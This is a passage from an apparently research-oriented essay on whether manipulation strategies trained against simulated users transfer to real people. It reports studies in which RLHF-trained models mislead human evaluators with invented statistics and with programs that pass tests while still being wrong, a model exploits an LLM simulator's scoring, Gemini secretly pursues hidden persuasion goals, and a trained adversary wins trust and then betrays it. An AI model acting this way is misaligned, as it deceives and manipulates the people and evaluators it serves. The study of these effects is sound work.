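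| Defense | Attacker | Attacker's wins | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the ring trick | New version of the ring trick | 56% | 65,536 |
| Examples of the ring trick | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
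| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. The program from the nine rounds rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against, but it was still vulnerable to new variations on the ring, which look very similar to a human player.

A researcher who finds an artifact in a user simulator can usually train it away. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to defend against them once the attacks were fixed. But a simulator that no longer responds to the known tricks may respond to similar ones, so the researcher has to repeat the whole search after each repair.

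Mistakes are also easier to identify in Go than in conversation. The rules of Go determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether KataGo made a mistake, whereas a researcher testing a simulated customer has to decide whether a person might have responded the same way.

### Strange inputs that work on people

Research on images shows why we can't safely conclude that a simulated customer's response is an artifact just because the message it obeyed seems absurd to us.

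Small changes to a picture that look like meaningless speckle to a person can make a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested the widespread assumption among researchers that such changes had no effect on human vision. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, for example into classifying a cat as a dog. Then they showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked which of two animals or vegetables they had seen.

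Any speckle might make a picture harder to recognize, so they needed a control with the same speckle but without its effect on the networks. They turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, so it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the cat. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of this design.

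Those changes were fairly large and may have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with much fainter changes and no time limit. In one of these, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, each altered to look more like a different object to the networks. They were asked, for example, which of two copies of an omelet picture looked more like a cat. People tended to pick the copy altered toward whichever object the question named.

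The effect was real but tiny. When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that had played no part in designing the changes. Chance is 50% for both. The transfer ratio, which is the effect on people divided by the effect on the model, was therefore

(52 − 50) / (85.3 − 50) ≈ 0.06

Faint speckle can make an omelet look very slightly more like a cat, though most people would presumably say it can't. A strategy that looks absurd may likewise exploit a real susceptibility that the simulator greatly exaggerates. If the strategy is harmless, the researcher can measure its effect on people and compare it with the effect of the same words in scrambled order, a control like the flipped pattern.

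How the researcher questions people also matters. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people bizarre images that networks confidently label as familiar objects, and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data. In two experiments with 48 possible labels, nearly 90% of participants had agreed with the network more often than chance, but the average participant had agreed on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.

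Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiment with ten of the images and four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared some obvious feature with the image, barely above the 25% expected by chance. One network classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano with very high confidence, but people had no strong reason to prefer that label to "lighter" or "table lamp". People seldom agreed with the network's label even when an image had fooled several networks.

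These were nonsense patterns rather than faintly altered photographs, so the results don't contradict Veerabadran's. But they do suggest that in the last step of a probe, the researcher should show judges the simulated customer's reply beside replies that real customers might plausibly have given. Judges who see it next to three ridiculous replies will probably call it believable.

### Checking a simulator's verdicts

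Human judges can also check a simulator directly by reviewing a sample of its decisions. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, did this for a simulated institution rather than a simulated user. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to earn points under 72 sets of simulated rules, 32 of them based on real regulations that once had loopholes. The model wrote a plan in plain English. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided which actions from a fixed list the plan contained, worked out their consequences and calculated the points. A plan could therefore score well by exploiting either the rules or the way Gemini read plans.

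Eight annotators checked 64 of Gemini's readings, judging whether the recorded actions were a reasonable interpretation of the plan. Two annotators reviewed each reading, and they accepted it in 115 of 128 judgments (89.8%). In 18 of the plans, Gemini had found no actions from the list, and the annotators accepted all of these readings. Both annotators accepted the reading for only 73.9% of the other 46 plans.

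The lower figure matters more, because plans earn points through their recorded actions. The sample also covered early, middle and late training, whereas an optimizer favors misreadings that raise the score. If Gemini misread 10 plans in 100, and five of those misreadings added points, those five plans could be the highest-scoring ones. A more demanding check would sample the highest-scoring plans and test whether errors tended to raise their scores. The annotators' check also can't detect errors in the consequences or the points, because the annotators didn't see them.

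Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the simulator's verdicts. They assembled 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt at the same stage of training, where one plan had earned points and the other had not. They showed the model each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time overall, 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to favor whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the model's strategies were not simply the result of gaming the simulator's preferences.

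That conclusion doesn't follow, because a policy can exploit a flaw it can't describe. The robots that slid along simulated walls did this. Similarly, a language model can learn to use a phrase that Gemini tends to misread, even if it can't pick out the better plan when asked.

Failing to predict a plan's score is also weak evidence that the model didn't exploit Gemini, because the score depends on the rules as well as on Gemini's quirks. If the failure showed that the model hadn't exploited Gemini, it would equally show that the model hadn't exploited the rules, which contradicts the paper's main finding. A good prediction would have been just as ambiguous, since the model might have understood the rules. Rewording the winning plans and scoring them with a different simulator would test for artifacts without relying on what the model can report.

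The paper's better evidence comes from its simulations based on real regulations, where about 91% of the strategies that the trained model found matched loopholes that regulators later closed. The language model that did the matching agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The simulator can't have invented loopholes that already existed in real regulations. The trained model may have learned about some of them beforehand, which would make its discoveries less impressive but wouldn't make them artifacts of the simulator.

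### Planting known faults

Each of these checks could be too weak to detect a bad simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested several sets of evaluation metrics in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting faults and seeing which metrics detected them.

The researchers started from real conversations in which people worked with AI agents on things like web apps and games. A language model wrote a profile of each person, including their goal, requirements and writing style. GPT-5.6-Terra then played that person in a new conversation with an agent. The researchers ran a normal version of each conversation and a version with one of ten faults, which they grouped by the kind of evaluation that ought to catch them.

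| Level of evaluation | What it compares | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for ranking agents | Rankings from simulated users with a reference ranking | Favoring one agent; staying dissatisfied however well the agent does |
| Simulated users as a group | Patterns of behavior with those of real users | Approving broken work; stopping too early; stating every requirement at the start |
| Individual conversations | Each simulated user with the person it represents | Pursuing another goal; forgetting requirements; changing writing style; switching language; debugging the agent's work |

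A set of metrics counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its metrics gave the faulty version a reliably lower score. The researchers' new set detected all ten faults. Two earlier sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six each, and VISTA detected five. The behavioral index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none.

All four earlier sets missed the simulated user that favored one agent. Such a user can sound natural and stick to its goal while forgiving one agent's errors, so reading its messages reveals little. The new set caught it by checking the agents' ranking. A simulated customer that favors a certain style of message would be similarly hard to notice in an evaluation of realism.

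When every simulated user approved broken work, VISTA's best metric almost always scored this faulty group above the normal one. The new metrics for group behavior also gave better scores to users who stopped too early. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting their conversations short made the totals look more realistic. The new set detected this fault only because another metric showed that the users had dropped some of their requirements.

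The perfect score overstates how well the metrics work, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the metrics, and because noticing a difference on average is easier than identifying a faulty conversation. When Zhou and colleagues set a threshold that let through 5% of conversations with faults at the individual level, their best metric kept only 10% of the normal simulated ones. It was much better at telling faulty simulations from real people, keeping 68% of the real conversations.

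The tests also revealed a fault that the researchers hadn't planted. A real user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. In one simulated conversation the agent delivered both images, and in another it only supplied prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". An agent trained with such a user could learn that describing the work is rewarded as highly as doing it.

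None of the ten faults involves manipulation, but the same method would work for it. A colleague could secretly instruct the gym's simulated customers to stay whenever a message mentions a lighthouse, or to ignore every deadline. The researcher would then run the probe without knowing what the colleague had changed, and count how many of the planted faults it found. If the probe detects each fault with probability p, it will find all ten with probability p¹⁰. That probability is 5% when p ≈ 0.74, so a probe that found all ten could still miss about a quarter of such faults. It could miss far more of the simulator's own faults, because a colleague can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

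## Strategies trained on models of human choice and tried on people

When a strategy is harmless, researchers can find out whether it exploits an artifact of the model or a real human susceptibility by trying it on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). For each game, they fitted a model to people's choices, trained a policy to exploit the model, and ran the policy on new participants.

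### Steering people between two squares

In the first game, a participant picks one of two squares 100 times. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. The policy, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the adversary, decides before each choice which squares will pay. It tries to get the participant to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can't reward the target every time. Participants never learn what the square they didn't pick would have paid, so a reward assigned to that square goes unnoticed.

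The experiment had three steps:

1. Fit the user model. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network, a kind that carries a summary of past events forward from one step to the next. The data were the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. Given a player's past choices and rewards, the network estimates the probability of each possible next choice.
2. Train the adversary. They froze the network and had it play the game while the adversary set the rewards. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, earning a point whenever the network picked the target.
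3. Run the adversary on people. They recruited 157 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The network no longer made any choices. It followed each person's choices and passed its running summary to the adversary, which used the summary to set the next rewards.

Some versions of the adversary went through 900,000 rounds of training, far too many to run on people.

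The adversary got the network to pick the target 76.4% of the time and people to pick it 70% of the time. Someone with no preference would pick it 50% of the time, so the transfer ratio is

(70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) = 20 / 26.4 ≈ 0.76

About three-quarters of the simulated effect carried over to people, compared with 6% of the effect of the faint speckle that made an omelet look slightly more like a cat.

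Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that some of the shortfall comes from differences between the people who supplied the data and the people who faced the adversary. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed, because the researchers compared 162 versions of the adversary (18 combinations of settings, each saved at nine points in training) and kept the one that did best against the network. Each version's score was an average over 2,000 simulated games, so luck can explain only a little of the gap, but the chosen version could still have exploited systematic errors in the network.

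In simulated games, the adversary usually began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the player was choosing the target regularly, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. It rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, but did so more often for a short time if the player began to switch. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. With these players, the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

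The adversary has little opportunity to exploit flaws in the model in this game. It has only four options at each step, since each of the two squares either gives a reward or doesn't, and the people in the original data had seen both outcomes on both squares many times. An unusual sequence of rewards could still cause extrapolation error, and Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks to ten units or fewer partly to avoid it. A chatbot can write almost any sentence, so a policy trained on simulated conversations has many more ways to reach situations the data doesn't cover.

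### How much depends on the model

Dezfouli and colleagues also tried their method on players whose rules they knew exactly. These were programs that used Q-learning, a standard model of how people and animals learn from rewards. A Q-learning player keeps an estimate Q of how well each square pays. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the square it picked:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice was rewarded and 0 if it wasn't, and α is a fraction that sets how fast the estimate changes. If α is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 without one. The player then tends to pick the square with the higher estimate.

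The researchers fitted a network to the choices of 1,000 Q-learning players and trained a new adversary on it. The adversary got the network to choose the target 73.8% of the time and the actual Q-learning players 73.4% of the time, a transfer ratio of 0.98. So the adversary works almost as well on the players as on the network when the players follow a simple rule and there are plenty of them to learn from, but people are harder to model.

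The two adversaries used different tactics. The adversary for Q-learning players placed only a few rewards on the target in the first half of the game and none on the other square. That was enough to keep the player's estimate of the target higher, because a Q-learning player doesn't revise its estimate of a square it isn't choosing. Toward the end, the adversary used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

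Dezfouli and colleagues then swapped the adversaries and ran each on the network fitted to the other kind of player.

| Adversary trained on | Target choices by the model of Q-learning players | Target choices by the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| The model of Q-learning players | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| The model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The adversary built for Q-learning kept about a third of its effect (8.1 points out of 23.8) when used against the model of people, and the adversary built for people kept only a fifth of its effect when used against the model of Q-learning players. These figures all come from simulations, and nobody tried the Q-learning adversary on people. They do show that two reasonable models of the same simple choice can lead to different conclusions about which strategies are dangerous. A researcher who tested the adversary built for people only on Q-learning players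 would have concluded it was nearly harmless, although it moved real people by 20 points.

### Mistakes and misplaced trust

In the second game, participants saw a series of 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of the series, and not press it for the rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the participant was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the rare shapes at random times.

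The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. The adversary moved the rare shapes toward the end of the session, when people in the original data had been more likely to make errors. It didn't put all of them there, probably because a cluster of rare shapes would have made people more alert.

An increase of 2.2 errors is small, but the adversary had very limited means of causing errors. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, with or without the adversary. If the adversary caused some people to reach that cutoff, the comparison understates its effect.

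The third game is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can give any amount of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted the network to data from 232 investors whose trustee had repaid at random. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

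The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, which led people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. When an investor handed over very little in an early round, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment next time. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee repaying at random. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, significantly narrowed the gap between the players' earnings. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

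The selfish adversary learned to win people's trust and then betray it, without being programmed to do so. It found this tactic because the network reproduced a real human tendency to invest more after a generous repayment. Training in simulation had correctly discovered a way to manipulate people, though in a game where the adversary could take at most a few dollars.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Learning to Lie*. They gave an AI assistant two models of how people's trust changes, and with either model, the assistant's well-timed wrong answers hurt the performance of student teams in a trivia game.

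A strategy trained on models of human choice can also serve people's interests. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which a planner divides a shared pool of money among four players. Each player keeps some of the money and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it goes back into the pool. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, trained a planner to maximize the networks' total earnings, and tested the planner on 40 groups of people. The groups earned more than under any of three rules the researchers had designed by hand, and the results closely matched the simulation.

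Koster and colleagues then used the simulated players to choose a simpler rule that imitated the planner. The networks predicted that the rule would do about as well as the planner, and it did, even though they hadn't been trained on data from it. So a fitted model can sometimes predict how people respond to a new policy, at least in a game with few possible moves. Koster and colleagues also retrained the networks on data from these experiments and used them to train a better planner. People earned more under this planner than under the simple rule, but they preferred the simple rule and found it fairer. The planner's reward included only earnings, not people's preferences or their sense of fairness.

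### A competition to bias people's choices

Dezfouli and colleagues took their first game from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition as a test of two ways to influence people. "Choice architects" rely on psychological principles, such as the outsized effect of first impressions, while "choice engineers" use a mathematical model of how people choose and search for whatever influences the model most.

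Competitors had to bias people toward the target under the same limit on rewards. In the static track, they fixed the whole schedule of rewards in advance. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to do this, so an engineer needs a model to search them. In the dynamic track, competitors submitted a program that could set each reward based on the participant's earlier choices. The rules called for a winner in each track.

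Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the idea with a simulated user that followed Q-learning. They compared schedules optimized for this user with a naive schedule, which put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. They also tried schedules optimized for the wrong model, CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration). CATIE combines several habits, including following trends and repeating earlier choices.

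| Schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Naive | 55% | – |
| Optimized for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The figures are the share of choices that went to the target. An engineer with the right model easily beat the naive schedule, but one with the wrong model did worse than someone using common sense. Letting the program react to the user's choices didn't help when the model behind it was wrong.

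### Who won?

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person faced one entry, and the organizers gradually dropped weaker entries so they could test the stronger ones on more people.

Two papers in *Nature Communications* seem to report conflicting outcomes. The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition alone. But *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that a program based on a psychological hunch beat every other entry. The program, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot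 and Stick"), led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time.

The likely explanation is that the papers cover different tracks. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a 2023 preprint of the organizers' results as covering the static track, so the CATIE schedule was apparently the static winner. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' confidence intervals for the difference between RaCaS and the leading static schedule imply that the static schedule reached about 65%.

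| Strategy | Type | Based on | Target choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS | Dynamic | A hunch about patterns | 69.8% |
| Leading static schedule, apparently the one based on CATIE | Static | A mathematical model | About 65% |
| Best static schedule from the RaCaS team | Static | Psychological intuition | About 64% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, tested outside the competition | Dynamic | A network fitted to people | 70% |

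RaCaS beat the static winner, but the comparison is uneven because a dynamic program can react to each person. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, that ability alone added 6 points, slightly more than RaCaS's lead. RaCaS also beat the other dynamic entries, which is a fairer comparison.

That doesn't show that intuition is better than modeling. Dezfouli and colleagues' dynamic adversary relied entirely on a fitted model and performed about as well as RaCaS in the same game, although with different participants.

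The advantage of modeling in the static track is also uncertain. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of how it designed its entries, reports that its intuitive static schedule did not differ significantly from the static winner. Technion UK's claim that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed intuition could still be true if the organizers compared that schedule with the intuitive schedules as a group.

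CATIE's success is more informative. In the 2019 simulation, a static schedule optimized for CATIE barely changed the Q-learning user's choices. If the winning schedule resembled that one, a researcher who tested it only on a Q-learning user would have judged it less effective than the naive schedule, even though it influenced people more than almost any other schedule in the static track.

### The pull of a pattern

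The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tried the team's static schedules in the lab and repeatedly said they had worked out the logic of the rewards. The team began to suspect that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option to see the pattern continue.

RaCaS therefore made the target predictable. At first, every second click on it earned a reward. The interval then lengthened in stages to every third, fourth and fifth click, and shortened again toward the end. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. After ten clicks in a row without a reward, the program switched to an easier pattern. RaCaS hid the other option's rewards by placing them on turns when the target was also due to give one, and saved any left over for the last few turns.

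The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target about twice as often as the other option but earned about 25 cents on average, the same as they could expect from clicking at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

The Q-learning formula has no term for patterns in when rewards arrive, so a reward that comes exactly when expected changes Q by the same amount as one that comes at random, if Q was the same beforehand. Suppose a gym gives its members a free smoothie on every third visit. A simulated member that follows Q-learning would respond to how often the smoothies come, but it wouldn't keep visiting for the satisfaction of working out the rule. If real members do, the simulation would understate the effect of the offer, and training on it wouldn't reward a policy for making the smoothies predictable.

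Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cause. People might like predictability itself, like the feeling of control it brings, or want to avoid the uncertainty of the other option. Ordinary reward learning must also explain some of the effect, because RaCaS hid the other option's rewards so well that, in participants' experience, the target yielded more reward per click. A simulated Q-learning user would learn this too, so it would probably respond to RaCaS, but too weakly.

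An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing RaCaS with a version that rewards the target just as often but at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest similar experiments, with programs whose rewards differ in regularity. There is strong evidence that RaCaS exploits a real susceptibility, but until someone runs these experiments, the evidence that the susceptibility is a love of patterns is only suggestive.

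The competition also tested a strategy on people that no simulator had selected. People who had spent hours clicking on the squares noticed something that the standard models left out, and the rules let them enter a strategy based on it regardless of how models scored it. The network that Dezfouli and colleagues fitted to human choices might have picked up the attraction if the records contained enough regular sequences, but ordinary reward schedules probably contain few as long as those in RaCaS.

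### Who is easiest to steer?

Some of the people who faced RaCaS chose the target almost every time, while others ignored the pattern.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such differences using the same two-option game and a game like the one with rare shapes. They fitted recurrent networks with only four units, small enough to plot how a player's preference changes after each outcome. A fixed point on such a plot is a preference that does not change when the same outcome repeats.

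In the two-option game, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If these are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, a player who keeps getting no reward from an option would drift toward choosing it 44% of the time without an adversary and 75% of the time with one. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond to rewards in general and doesn't just push them from one choice to the next.

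George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The people who resisted, about 36%, had started out nearly indifferent between the options. They propose that auditors fit such networks to a platform's behavior logs and flag users whose fixed points drift outside the normal range.

The prediction may be less impressive than it looks, because some negative correlation appears automatically if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point. People who start low have more room to rise, and people whose starting point was underestimated will seem to have risen. The proposed audit would also need to rule out harmless causes of drift, such as improvements to the product. The fixed points are properties of fitted networks rather than of people, so an error in a network could look like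 a change in a person's mind.

If the prediction holds for new participants, it would help researchers design simulated users. They could give the simulated users the range of starting points found in real people and check whether a policy learns to single out the users who are easiest to steer.

### A few cents and a few minutes

All the tests of steering between two options involved very small stakes. Participants in the competition received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward, so falling for RaCaS instead of dividing their choices evenly made a difference of about three cents, which few people would think hard about. People might be more careful with a month's rent, though a larger prize could also make a convincing pattern harder to give up.

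Two differences suggest that steering people would be harder outside the laboratory. The participants had no initial reason to prefer either square, whereas a gym customer who asks to cancel has already decided to leave. The adversary also controlled every reward a participant saw, but a chatbot usually controls only what it writes, and the customer can check its claims or ask a friend.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a warning from research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Published studies reported sizable effects, but a meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished failures estimated the average effect at 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Nudges don't usually adapt to each person as RaCaS did, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to expect laboratory effects this large in ordinary life. Shani-Narkiss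 and colleagues accept that RaCaS may work less well in the real world, but they also think better tuning could improve it, since they chose many of its details arbitrarily.

The transfer ratio of 0.76 has the same limits, because it describes one adversary in a two-button game, and that adversary's user model came from people playing the same game. The ratio for a false deadline or an appeal to guilt could be much lower or above 1, and only tests of conversational influence can show which.

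A game of 100 clicks is also too short for anyone to become dependent on a square, or to discover the trick and warn others. Koster and colleagues had some groups play three games in a row, and their planner worked better each time, but it was making the players richer, so they had good reason to cooperate. Someone who played three games against the selfish trustee would probably invest less in the third.

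## Testing conversational influence on people

Researchers have seldom taken a strategy learned from simulated conversations and tried it on people. Most experiments on conversational influence use instructions the researchers wrote themselves.

### Wrong answers that people accept

An early exception, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more accurate or only more convincing. In RLHF, a developer trains a chatbot to score well with a reward model fitted to people's ratings.

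Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it against a reward model fitted to ratings of similar arguments, and separately against a general reward model fitted to people's preferences between chatbots. In the other, a model wrote a program. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests available.

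Human evaluators then judged whether the models' answers were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| Trained against | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for story questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
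| General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models, but they believed statistics and quotations that those models had invented. Some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never been given those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators much less often.

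The two simple tests acted as a crude simulated evaluator. The strategy worked on both this evaluator and the human evaluators because the simulated one never ran a difficult test and the humans seldom did.

The story experiment was less like ordinary training than it had seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the story, couldn't penalize a wrong one, so the policy could improve its score only by arguing more plausibly.

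Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human evaluators can't check everything either.

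Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, for which the code had truncated only about 30% of problem descriptions. They also did not repeat the human study, so its results stand. Evaluators who could consult the whole story approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, so a strategy learned from a crude stand-in for evaluators can mislead real ones. But the study is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would find such a strategy.

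*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect of RLHF. After training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more common. These results describe the model's answers and how evaluators rated them, but don't show whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

### Can a model predict what will persuade people?

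If models could predict persuasion accurately, researchers would need far fewer human participants. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) describes an early, unsuccessful attempt to use models this way. Its 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. Anthropic tried to have models do the same, but their scores did not correlate well with people's.

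Anthropic suggests that the models may have favored their own arguments, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or lacked the social understanding the task requires. Only three people rated each argument, so noise in the human scores may also have weakened the correlation.

The study included a control that would be useful for testing simulators. Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely changed. If a simulated user changes its opinion in the same test, it is probably just being agreeable.

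A model trained on people's reactions did better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how persuasive each chatbot reply would be, using 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot had tried to change someone's political opinion. In new conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two of Meta's open Llama models, this increased the average shift in people's opinions by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. With leading commercial models, the gain was only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were more alike.

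The conditions here favored a simulated strategy, because the reward model had learned from people having the same kind of conversation and choosing among 12 drafts is a fairly limited search. Training a chatbot against the same reward model for thousands of rounds could lead to conversations unlike any in the records, where the reward model would make larger errors.

In 2026, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that ordinary role-playing models gave emotional appeals less weight than people do. Akbulut and colleagues studied the persuader instead, counting how many of Gemini 3 Pro's replies in conversations about public policy contained a manipulative cue, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt or fear.

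| Instructions to Gemini | With real participants | With simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal without deceiving anyone | 8.8% | 22.3% |

Akbulut and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how real and simulated participants behave. They could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no real person would see the result, which may explain part of the difference. The simulated rates were more than twice the rates with people, and they measure only attempts at manipulation, not success.

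### What the large experiments found

The reply-selection test was part of a much larger project, later published in *Science*. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, for an average of about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted their ratings 11.8 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

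Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But the March GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to present facts and evidence. False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Much of the effect may therefore have been ordinary persuasion, although people can't weigh evidence properly when a third of it is wrong.

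Persuasiveness can be measured against other persuaders as well as against a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Two other experiments tested manipulation more directly. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to different AI assistants for financial and emotional decisions. Assistants given only a manipulative objective influenced people about as much as those also given established psychological strategies. But a trial this small could easily miss a moderate difference between the two.

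Akbulut and colleagues had participants discuss a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini secretly promoted one option. A control group read cards that also favored one option. Among participants who began on the other side, these shares switched:

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to use manipulative cues |
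|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In conversations about public policy, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate people, but this had little effect on how many people changed their minds. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Gemini may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires.

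Few of the tactics in these experiments came from a simulation.

| Experiment | Where the tactics came from | When researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Training against crude stand-ins for evaluators | During the task |
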